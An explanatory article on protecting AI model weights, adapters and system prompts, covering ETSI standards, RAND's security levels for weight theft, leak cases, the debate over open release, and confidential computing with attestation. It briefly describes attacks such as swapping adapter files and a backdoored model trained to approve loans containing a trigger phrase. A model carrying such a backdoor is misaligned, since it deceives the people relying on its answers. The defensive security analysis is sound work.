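# AI Models as Protected Assets: Supervision, Observability and Explainability from Design to Retirement

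## What a trained model is, and the three states in which it needs protection

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. Programmers write the general form of the function. In a process called training, a computer works through examples to find the numbers inside the function that determine what it does. Banks, hospitals, software firms and governments run trained models, so thieves and saboteurs have reasons to attack these models. AI security is the part of cybersecurity that deals with such attacks.

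Much of the work of protecting a trained model is ordinary security applied to a new kind of file: encrypting the disk and the network link, and controlling who holds the keys. But while a model is running, it usually sits decrypted in the computer's memory, along with the questions people have asked it. What is exposed at that point depends on what a model is made of.

### Architecture, weights and activations

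The architecture is the plan of the calculation: how many steps it has, how large each one is, which operation follows which. The weights are the numbers that training fills in. In the simplest kind of neural network the calculation runs through a stack of layers, and layer $k$ computes

$$h_k = g(W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the input in numerical form, $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the weights of layer $k$, and $g$ is a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate results $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are the activations. Layers in current language models are more elaborate, but they too use the same weights for every request and compute new activations each time.

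A single unit with weights 2 and −1 shows why this matters for security. The input (3, 4) gives 2·3 − 1·4 = 2, and the input (1, 5) gives −3, which $g$ turns into 0. If an intruder changes the second weight from −1 to 1, the first input gives 10 instead of 2, and the second gives 7 instead of 0. The output also changes for every other pair of positive numbers, including pairs the unit has not yet received.

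ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), a report from the European telecommunications standards body, describes training as a loop. Engineers run the model on data for which they know the desired output, adjust the weights to make the result more accurate, and repeat until the accuracy is acceptable. The usual adjustment is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta \, \nabla L(W)$$

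where $L$ measures how wrong the outputs are, the gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the error grows fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size. For a language model the desired output is mostly just the next piece of a text that somebody has already written.

Large training runs can take weeks, so engineers save snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. A late checkpoint is already a working model, so it is worth stealing even if the company never releases it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to fit it to a task or change its manner. It costs much less than the original training, and ETSI treats it as a weak point because a few samples can be enough to turn a pre-trained network to malicious purposes. Inference is running the trained model on an input to get an output.

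Not every standard uses these words. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) defines training, inference and prompt (the input that directs a model's response), but not weights, activations or checkpoint. Its definitions refer to "parameters", and the phrase "model weights" appears once in its provisions. It defines inference in the logical sense of drawing conclusions from premises, rather than as the matrix multiplication a server performs when it runs a model.

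### One request, from arrival to answer

A language model that is small by present standards might have about 7 billion weights in 32 layers, with each layer working on lists of 4,096 numbers. Each number, weights included, takes up two bytes. Before any request comes in, the server reads the weights from disk into the memory of an accelerator, a chip built for large amounts of parallel arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). The weights fill about 14 gigabytes there and may stay for days while the server uses them to answer everybody's requests.

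A user's question crosses the network in encrypted form, and the server decrypts it into readable text in ordinary memory. The application usually adds a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and perhaps documents it has fetched. Software then splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each one a number. For each token, the accelerator looks up a list of 4,096 numbers in a table that is part of the weights.

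These lists go through the 32 layers, each of which produces activations. The next computation overwrites most of these activations within a fraction of a second, but for every token each layer keeps two lists, called keys and values, because they are used to process later tokens. In this model they take up 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or roughly half a megabyte, per token, so a conversation of 2,000 tokens leaves the accelerator holding about a gigabyte of activations that are a transformed copy of what the user wrote.

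The last layer yields a score for every token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The server turns the tokens back into words, encrypts the answer and sends it. Some data tends to remain on the server afterwards. The question and answer may go into a log, the keys and values may stay in memory so that a follow-up question runs faster, and memory that nobody has wiped keeps its contents until other data overwrites them.

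During the computation, one machine holds material from several owners: the developer's weights, the operator's system prompt, the user's question and the unfinished answer, plus activations derived from all of them. Anyone who can read that memory can copy all of it, and write access is enough to change the answer without modifying any stored file.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

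Security engineers split protection into three properties, which ETSI's problem statement defines. Confidentiality is the assurance that only authorised people can access information. A model loses confidentiality when, for example, a company ships it to run on customers' devices and a customer copies the weights.

Availability means authorised users can reach and use an asset on demand. If an attacker feeds a model inputs that make it malfunction until the operator has to take it offline, the attacker has compromised its availability, even though the weights are still secret and intact.

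ETSI defines integrity as "assurance of the accuracy and completeness of information and processing methods". The most obvious violation for a model is an intruder replacing the deployed file with another, so that every user gets answers from the wrong model. The definition also covers processing methods, so the machine must process the correct file as intended.

Even ETSI's own report uses "integrity" in two senses. The part on deployment puts input attacks, such as changing a few pixels of an image so that the system misidentifies it, under integrity. The part on attack types notes that an input attack need not compromise the system's integrity at all, since the system behaves as it should and only the input has changed. Both readings are defensible. The first concerns whether the answer was right, and the second concerns whether the machine carried out the computation its owner intended.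 Security controls on the machine can establish that the computation ran as intended, but not that the answer was right, because a badly trained model gives bad answers even when it runs correctly.

### In transit, at rest, in process

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (TS 104 224, 2025) distinguishes three states in which the integrity of data can fail. Data in transit moves through space, data at rest moves through time, and data in process, which much of the industry calls data in use, is being acted upon. The clause covers data and where it comes from, but a model's weights are also data, so the same three states apply to them.

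The usual way to check whether a model has changed in transit or at rest is with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. The sender and recipient each compute the hash, and if the two match, the file has not changed on the way. A stored file can be checked the same way, by comparing its current hash with one computed earlier. EN 304 223 requires developers who make model components available to others to publish hashes for them.

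This test breaks down for a model in process, because processing is meant to change data. For the request above, the weights should stay constant during inference, so in principle one could still check their hash in memory. But the activations did not exist before the request came in, so nobody has a reference hash to compare them with. In training, the weights themselves are supposed to change at every step, and engineers would conclude that the run had stalled if the hash stayed the same overnight.

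The processing itself therefore needs assurance that the approved code ran with the approved weights on the input that actually arrived, and that nobody interfered on the way. ETSI draws this conclusion in one sentence and does not discuss methods there. It says that integrity in transit and at rest "shall" be assured, but that the integrity of processing "should" be. In ETSI's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so assurance is only recommended for processing, the state that is hardest to check.

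Keeping a model confidential presents a similar difficulty. Encryption protects a model on a stolen disk from a thief who lacks the key, but a processor ordinarily has to compute on decrypted weights, so this protection ends when the model is in use.

### From design to retirement

All of this happens at particular phases of a model's life, and different people are in charge of each. Four phases are enough for most purposes: design, training, production and retirement. Published schemes divide the life cycle differently. ETSI's problem statement lists nine stages, from data acquisition to updates, and identifies training as the most critical because it establishes the model's baseline behaviour. EN 304 223 has five phases, and *Secure AI Adoption 2026* (NCSC-IE, 2026), guidance for public bodies from Ireland's national cyber security centre, uses the same five. *AI Security Guide and Risk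 Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, uses four.

| Phase | What people do in it | EN 304 223 | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose the purpose, data, architecture and controls | Secure design | Design |
| Training | Train, fine-tune and test the model | Secure development | Develop |
| Production | Put the model to work, watch it and update it | Secure deployment; secure maintenance | Deploy; Operate |
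| Retirement | Withdraw the model and delete what belongs to it | Secure end of life | No phase of its own |

The fit is rough in places. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, the part of RAND's guide that deals with phases, lists decommissioning under both design and operation, presumably because it has to be planned at the start. It also lists the weights under deployment, as an asset to guard, although training produces them. EN 304 223 puts its rule on limiting how fast customers may query a model under secure development, but such a limit only has an effect once the model is in production.

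A model can also go through the same phase more than once. Under EN 304 223, developers should treat a major update as a new version of the model and test it again, which returns a model in production to the testing stage. Most controls apply in more than one phase. Of the 15 families of controls in RAND's table, 11 apply in all four. Monitoring of the running system is one of the exceptions, because it starts only at deployment.

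### The baseline standard, EN 304 223

EN 304 223 sets out 13 principles, which ETSI breaks down into 72 numbered provisions. Four principles concern design: training staff about AI threats, designing for security as well as performance, analysing threats, and making sure humans can take responsibility for the system. Five concern development: the inventory of assets, the infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. One covers what operators tell users at deployment. Two concern updates and monitoring during maintenance, and the last is about disposing of data and models properly.

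Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions, deployment for 5, maintenance for 8 and end of life for 2. This slightly overstates the emphasis on the early phases, because some of their provisions, such as the query limit, also affect running systems, but two provisions is still not much for retirement.

The standard addresses developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who build it into their own infrastructure and keep it running; and data custodians, who control the data's permissions and integrity. For nearly every principle, the standard specifies which of these roles it mainly applies to. One organisation can hold several roles, so a firm that deploys its own model is both developer and operator. End-users appear mostly as people the others must inform and protect. The standard excludes systems that academics build purely for research and will never deploy.

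ETSI, one of only three bodies that the European Union officially recognises as European standards organisations, adopted EN 304 223 as a European Standard on 8 December 2025 and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026). The standard succeeds a technical specification of April 2025. According to Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, the British government's voluntary code was the intended basis for that specification. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

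The standard is not law. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. An organisation adopts the standard by choice or because a customer's contract requires it. The standard sets only minimum requirements, and ETSI concedes in one provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations have applied the controls.

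The standard's minimum requirements are also weaker in some places than in others. Developers have to publish hashes, put proportionate protections around weights that could be confidential and, together with operators, find measures to secure their "training and processing pipelines". That last phrase is about as close as the standard comes to covering data in process, and none of its 72 provisions mentions the memory in which a model runs. ETSI covered the subject in a separate specification of May 2026, TS 104 033, for the computing platforms that host AI. It lists the protection of AI assets in transmission and storage as one service and their protection during processing as another, which implies that the first does not provide the second. An operator who has encrypted every disk and network link still needs to protect the model in memory, where it is decrypted while it answers requests.

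## In what sense a model is an asset

Protecting a model in memory costs money and usually slows it down, so an operator has to decide which models warrant it. A protected asset is something of value that has a named owner, an inventory entry, a threat analysis and controls for its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A valuable model that lacks these is not a protected asset. Suppose an engineer at an insurance firm fine-tunes a copy of the claims model and leaves it on a test server. The copy would be as valuable to a thief as the official model, but because nobody has listed it, nobody patches the server or notices when someone steals the file.

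The provisions of ETSI EN 304 223 supply most of the definition of an asset, although the standard does not define the term. Principle 5 requires developers, system operators and data custodians to keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets, including their interdependencies, and to track, authenticate and version them. Principle 3 requires a threat analysis. The requirement for a named owner comes from general practice. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, calls for an inventory that includes owners.

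### What the inventory has to hold

Principle 5 does not specify what belongs in the inventory. ETSI's implementation guide (TR 104 128, 2025), written for the specification that preceded the standard, lists datasets, models, software dependencies, hardware and system configurations. Its advice on backups adds weight files, fine-tuning checkpoints and system prompts. The guide's lists omit adapters, which are easy to overlook because they are small.

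An adapter is a set of extra weights that fine-tuning produces while the original weights stay as they are. In the most common form, the model computes with

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $W$ is an original weight matrix and $B$ and $A$ are two thin ones. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With $B$ of size 4,096 × 8 and $A$ of size 8 × 4,096, the adapter adds only 65,536. For the 7-billion-weight model described earlier, adapting four such matrices in each of the 32 layers gives a file of about 17 megabytes, against 14 gigabytes for the model. An intruder who swaps that file changes the model's answers while the hash of the main weight file still matches.

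| Item | What a thief gets by copying it | What a saboteur gets by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The working model | Control over every answer |
| Checkpoints | A slightly older working model | A corrupted version to fall back on |
| Adapters | The owner's specialisation, given the base model | New behaviour on top of an intact base file |
| System prompts | The operator's instructions and limits | New standing instructions for all users |
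| Training data | Personal, licensed or secret records | Bad behaviour in the next model |
| Code | Methods, and flaws to exploit | A way into most of the other items |
| Configuration | A map of the system, sometimes with passwords | Safeguards switched off |
| Logs | Users' questions and answers | An intrusion nobody can reconstruct |

Few organisations have all eight. A company that builds a chatbot on a language model rented from a provider never holds the weights. ETSI's guide tells such a company to back up its system prompts, prompt templates, access details for the provider's service, and the documents the chatbot searches.

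### How a model differs from a database and from a program

A model's value lies in how it responds to inputs, including ones nobody has tried yet, and it cannot be divided the way a database can. A bank's customer database is valuable for its records. A thief who copies half of it gets half the customer records, a clerk can check any entry against the paperwork, and the bank can let a branch employee open one account without seeing the others. But a thief who copies 16 of a model's 32 layers gets very little. Every request runs through all the layers, so the owner cannot give a user only the part that concerns them.

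Users of a model need only its answers, unlike users of a database, who have to read its records. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that most uses of the weights inside a company do not require unrestricted read access, so the company can put the weights behind an interface that returns results and resists copying.

A model is not entirely distinct from a database, because it memorises some of its training examples. ETSI wants threat analyses to cover model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs. A hospital that trains a model on patient files should therefore treat the weights partly as patient data, although it cannot remove one patient from them as it would delete a row from a database.

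A model is also harder to inspect than ordinary software. A reviewer with a program's source code can find the line that lets a certain user skip the password check, and specialists can recover much of the logic even from the compiled file. A weight file consists of billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule. If somebody has trained a model to approve any loan application that contains a particular phrase, a reviewer cannot discover this by reading the file. ETSI expects that developers will discover poisoned training data after training, "if at all".

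Some weight-file formats can carry executable code along with the numbers, and ETSI's guide recommends scanning third-party models for attacks that exploit this. A clean scan means only that the file is safe to open, so a buyer has to rely on tests and records of the file's origin to assess the model's learned behaviour.

### RAND's study of weight theft

The usual framework for thinking about stolen weights comes from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at companies that build frontier models (the most capable of their time). The study examined which attacks various kinds of attackers could carry out and what it would take to stop them.

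RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on weights because they combine the results of costly computing power, data and improvements in method. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids these costs and needs only the architecture, which may be deducible from the weights, and computers for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would buy over 15 trillion tokens.

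Large weights are harder to steal because they take longer to copy out. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and sending one terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than two hours. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, it takes eleven and a half days. Ordinary answers would still get through, because a megabyte holds roughly 250,000 tokens of text. Under the same limit, a 14-gigabyte model could be copied out in less than four hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence with little effect on legitimate use, and others thought them both ineffective and harmful.

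The study lists 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. RAND included a vector if there was evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several of them testified to unpublicized cases. Many are familiar, such as cracking passwords or attacking software that nobody has updated. Two, extraction and distillation, copy a model through its answers. Another 12 involve physical access or people, from bribery and extortion to an armed break-in. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because even the best encryption does not stop a bribed employee who has the key.

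RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level (SL) to match each one.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Who carries them out | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Individual professionals, capable groups making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, external reviews |
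| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Copy-resistant interfaces, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the best of these institutions (OC5) | The most capable states, a handful of times | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

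Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND defines SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the rest. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" the attackers its level covers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND thought SL5 was not achievable in 2024, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

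These levels rest on expert judgement, and RAND did not validate them by attacking companies at each level. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They agreed that confidential computing, which protects weights while they are in use, was the right next step. RAND assigned it to SL4 and judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

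### Know-how has no file to lock up

Learning how a company trains its models could help a competitor with every model it builds afterwards, whereas stealing weights gives it only one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to this know-how. It lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposes five insight security levels for the same five classes of attacker.

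An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. For example, a company might find that changing the step size $\eta$ on a certain schedule during training produces an equally good model with half the computing power. The schedule is in the source code, a planning document, several chat threads and the experiment records, and everyone who worked on it knows it. A colleague could pass it on in one sentence, and a visitor could read it off a screen. A limit on outgoing traffic might delay the transfer of a terabyte of weights by days, but it doesn't protect the schedule, which is too short to be slowed down.

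Since the company cannot lock the insight away, it has to limit how many people and systems hold all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this compartmentalisation the central principle of their framework, which has five levels. The lower two mostly extend normal business security and need-to-know rules. The third adds formal classification, divided networks and controls on insiders. The top two could involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. Some of these measures would require government support and years of preparation.

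Researchers make progress largely by telling each other what worked, so restricting who can see research insights slows the work it is meant to protect. A company can put weights behind an interface and let its researchers carry on almost as before, but researchers cannot build on a training method that is kept from them. The framework leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting despite the slower research.

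### What developers, the EU and NIST ask for

Some developers have adopted RAND's ideas in their own policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses the security levels to recommend how well a model should be secured once it reaches a given capability. Anthropic announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. RAND's experts had disagreed about this measure.

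The European Union's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply. Signatories state which attackers, including insiders, their security should withstand. They keep a registry of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, which is in effect a compulsory inventory entry for the weights. They also encrypt the weights in storage and transit, decrypt them only into memory that does not retain data, and use confidential computing where appropriate.

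The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. It also ends once a developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. The EU thus treats the secrecy of weights as important only while the model is more capable than those freely available.

American guidance is still in draft. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary version of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), on 16 December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI and has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The framework's "Identify" function includes asset inventories, so an organisation that already follows the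 framework would add its models to an existing list.

Comments on the draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release an initial public draft later that year. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), which NIST put online in August, still refers to the next draft as future work. Workshop participants had asked for consistent terms and more specific guidance. No later draft seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The profile will not be binding, but Mondaq's legal commentary *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may use it to judge whether a company's security was reasonable.

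### Leaks, thefts and trade secrets

RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time was permanently leaked. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online shortly after the company started sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Both leaks apparently came from people the developer had trusted with the file, so neither required a break-in.

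No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that an outsider has stolen the weights of a closed frontier model, but this is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a company without good access records might not notice the theft.

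When an owner does learn of a theft, the main legal remedy is usually trade-secret law, partly because it is unsettled whether copyright covers numbers produced by training. American federal law protects information that derives economic value from being secret, provided that the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret". The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances".

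The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how the test works. According to the indictment, Ding copied text from internal files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, so Google did not detect the copying immediately. Google had guarded its buildings, restricted access to its network and monitored data transfers. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. To convict him, the jury had to accept that Google's measures were reasonable, even though they had not stopped him. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates them, not model weights.

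An inventory also has legal value, because an owner who cannot tell a court how many copies of the weights exist, or who could open them, will have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. Even an owner who wins may not regain trade secret protection, since it ends once the information is generally known, and publishing the weights ends it immediately.

### The argument for special protection

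Those who treat weights as a special kind of asset usually argue that a model's value is concentrated in its weights and that whoever holds them escapes the owner's safeguards. They conclude that weights need more protection than data.

It is hard to dispute that the weights hold most of a frontier model's value, given what they cost to produce. The claim about safeguards is also sound. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, limit their number, keep logs and close accounts, but none of these controls comes with a copy of the weights. The copy does keep the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, but the new holder can undo much of that training by fine-tuning, and the company cannot recall the copy.

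The conclusion does not quite follow, though, because a bank cannot control or recall a stolen copy of its customer database either. The argument has to rest on differences between weights and data. One difference is that a stolen database contains a fixed set of facts, while a thief can keep using a stolen model to produce new outputs for any purpose. Another is that weights in use stay decrypted in memory for long periods. These differences justify additional kinds of protection, such as copy-resistant interfaces and encrypted memory, but they do not show that every model needs them.

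A small in-house classifier may need to be kept secret because of what it protects, even if its weights might take only an hour to retrain and nobody could do much harm with its abilities. One example is the fraud detector in ETSI's guide, which a mid-size software company adapts from an openly available model. A fraudster with a copy can test thousands of fake transactions at home until one passes, without triggering a query limit or an alert. Sensible protection is still modest. For this case ETSI recommends restricted access, logging, encryption of the stored file and alerts when somebody opens it, whereas an isolated data centre would cost far more than the fraud it prevented.

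Most of the weights in a fine-tuned copy of an open model are already public. The owner's contribution is the difference between the new weights and the old ones, and a thief who has the base model needs only that difference. If a law firm fine-tunes an open model on its confidential cases, the resulting 17-megabyte adapter may well be the most sensitive file it has, because it could reveal something about clients. The firm then has the same reason to protect the adapter as it has to protect other confidential data.

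The argument is hardest to make for openly released weights. They can be as valuable as any others, and anyone who downloads them is free of the developer's safeguards, but there is no point in keeping them confidential. RAND leaves such models out of its study because securing particular copies no longer has any value. ETSI's guide marks query rate limits as "not applicable" to them.

### The case for open release

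Advocates of open release argue that secrecy is often the wrong goal. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines does not have to send patient records to a supplier, and the supplier cannot withdraw or change the model. Outside researchers can examine the weights and find faults that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. If only a few companies hold capable models, everyone else depends on their prices, policies and security.

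The risk of theft strengthens the case for publishing model weights. If RAND's more pessimistic experts are right that no company can keep out the most capable states, keeping a model closed denies it to hospitals, universities and small firms, but possibly not to the intelligence services that worry security planners most. Publishing the weights would at least give defenders the same tool as attackers.

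Secrecy also gives a developer only a short lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, someone who steals a new model's weights gets similar capabilities about four months before they could download them in an open model. A developer could work for years to reach SL5, and hamper its own research, to protect each model's lead for those few months. Under the EU's code, the security commitment might stop applying to each model after about the same time.

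This is a strong argument against guarding every model as if it were a state secret, but it is weaker for the most advanced models. Any single figure for the lag averages over many abilities, and the gap could be much wider for a particular dangerous one, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. Having that ability even four months before everyone else would be useful to an attacker, and equally useful to defenders who needed time to repair the flaws. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. They can stop at any time, but they cannot take back a model they have already released. RAND holds that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. This seems right, although RAND called the assessment of such risks a nascent field.

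A model's integrity needs protecting whether or not its weights should be kept secret. A hospital that uses an open model to summarise X-ray reports needs the file on its server to be the one it tested, even though others can have the same weights. For open models, ETSI's guide recommends a register of versions, hashes to detect unauthorised changes, and secure copies to roll back to. Open release makes these measures more important, because anyone can fine-tune a public model to leave out certain findings and upload the result under a similar name. They can also publish a hash that matches the altered file, so the hospital has to get its reference hash from the original developer.

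## Protecting a model while it is running

A processor ordinarily has to compute on decrypted weights, because encryption replaces each weight with a random-looking number, and multiplying by those numbers would produce nonsense. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, treats full access to the inputs, outputs and weights as a requirement of inference. An operator protecting a running model therefore has to control who else can access the memory that holds the decrypted weights.

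### Who can read a server's memory

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient letters. A software company owns the model, and a cloud provider owns the server. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the host operating system, the hypervisor, another tenant or anyone with physical access could read both the weights and the letters on such a server.

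An administrator of the host operating system can copy a program's memory to a file with ordinary debugging tools. The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines that behave like separate computers, can normally read all of their memory, so an intruder who takes it over can too. Another tenant, a customer who rents a different virtual machine on the same hardware, can read the program's data only through a flaw in the separation between virtual machines or from memory that nobody has wiped. A technician in the data centre can bypass the software altogether by attaching equipment to the memory modules.

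### Sealing off part of the machine

Confidential computing means running a workload inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the machine's operator and other software cannot read, or alter without detection. The processor encrypts this memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate an entire virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX for complex workloads, but TDX users have to trust a whole operating system inside the isolated area, while SGX users need to trust only a small library.

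Large models run on GPUs, which lie outside the processor's sealed area. NVIDIA first extended the protection to a GPU with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Much of the design is proprietary, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents and from intercepted communication between NVIDIA's software and the chip. To provide the protection, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on the processor. The two encrypt the data they exchange because an attacker could tap the connection between them.

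Published accounts disagree about whether a model's weights are encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid describe them as encrypted. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be in plaintext there at runtime, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise place unencrypted data in the accelerator's private memory. The two technical studies used different chips, but Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the security rather than testing it, so it is safer to treat the weights in GPU memory as readable. Isolation inside the chip and the chip's packaging protect them. The memory is in the same package as the GPU, and anyone who opens the package to probe the memory will probably destroy it.

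### A confidential request, step by step

The software company first encrypts the weights and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. It puts the decryption key in a key management service, a separate system that releases or uses keys only under a set policy. It also needs an enclave program, which runs in the sealed area, loads the model and answers requests. This program handles both the decrypted weights and the patient letters, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit its source code. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the source code itself and checks that the result matches the published program bit for bit.

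When the cloud provider starts the confidential virtual machine, the hardware computes a hash, called a measurement, of each piece of software as it loads. This process is called measured boot. On the GPU, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before launching it. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, then agrees on a shared secret with the GPU, and both use it to derive the keys that encrypt their traffic.

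The sealed environment must now prove to a remote key service what it is running. It creates a new pair of keys: a public key that anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key that stays in the sealed memory and is the only way to decrypt it. The environment then obtains an attestation report, signed by the hardware, that contains the measurements and the public key. The GPU supplies its own report, signed with a key derived from an identity that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture.

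The key service checks that the signatures trace back to the chip manufacturers and compares the measurements with those of the approved software. If any measurement differs, the service does not send the key that decrypts the weights. If everything matches, it encrypts that key with the public key from the report and sends it back. The message travels over the cloud provider's network, but the provider cannot decrypt it.

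The enclave program can now decrypt the weights and pass them to the GPU through the encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second on this channel, so the 14-gigabyte model described earlier would take about a second and a half to load.

The hospital's software can also check an attestation report and use the public key in it to encrypt a letter, which then stays unreadable until it reaches the enclave. A service can instead decrypt the letter when it reaches the cloud provider and forward it to the enclave, but the provider can then read it, so this protects only the weights. In either case, the model computes its summary as usual and the service encrypts it for return to the hospital. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, so it does not delay individual requests.

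This procedure provides much of the assurance for data in process that ETSI recommends without explaining how to get it. A remote party can check which code the machine loaded, and the software company can encrypt the weights in a way that reveals any change to them. But the measurements describe the software only at launch, so the report will look the same if an intruder later gets in through a flaw in the approved program.

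### Where the key is kept

With attestation, a thief needs permission from the key service to read the weights, rather than just knowledge of the key. The people who can edit that service's policy therefore become a target.

The most convenient place for the key service is the cloud that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, edit the policy and decrypt them without breaking into the sealed environment. The cloud provider could technically do the same. Running the service on the owner's own machine removes this risk, but the owner then has to build a secure key store and check attestation reports correctly, which is hard. A third option is to generate and keep the key inside the sealed environment. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, but some current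 systems lack the permanent storage that would make it easy.

An owner also has to withdraw permissions. Suppose the software company finds a flaw in version 1 of its enclave program and replaces that version with version 2. If the key service still accepts the measurements of version 1, an attacker can run the old program on genuine hardware, receive the key and exploit the flaw.

### What each party still has to trust

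NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential computing assigns responsibilities to each party and lists threats that the technology does not address. Combined with the analysis by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it gives roughly the following division of responsibilities for the hospital's service.

| Party | What the sealed environment should remove | What the party still depends on |
|---|---|---|
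| Model owner (software company) | The provider's ability to read weights on disk or in memory | Chip makers, the key service, the enclave program, physical security of the server |
| Customer (hospital) | The provider's ability to read letters and answers, if encryption runs all the way to the sealed area | All of the above, plus an honest program from the model owner and an application that does not log the letters |
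| Infrastructure operator (cloud provider) | The need to handle weights and letters in readable form | Chip makers, and an enclave program that does not leak its clients' data |

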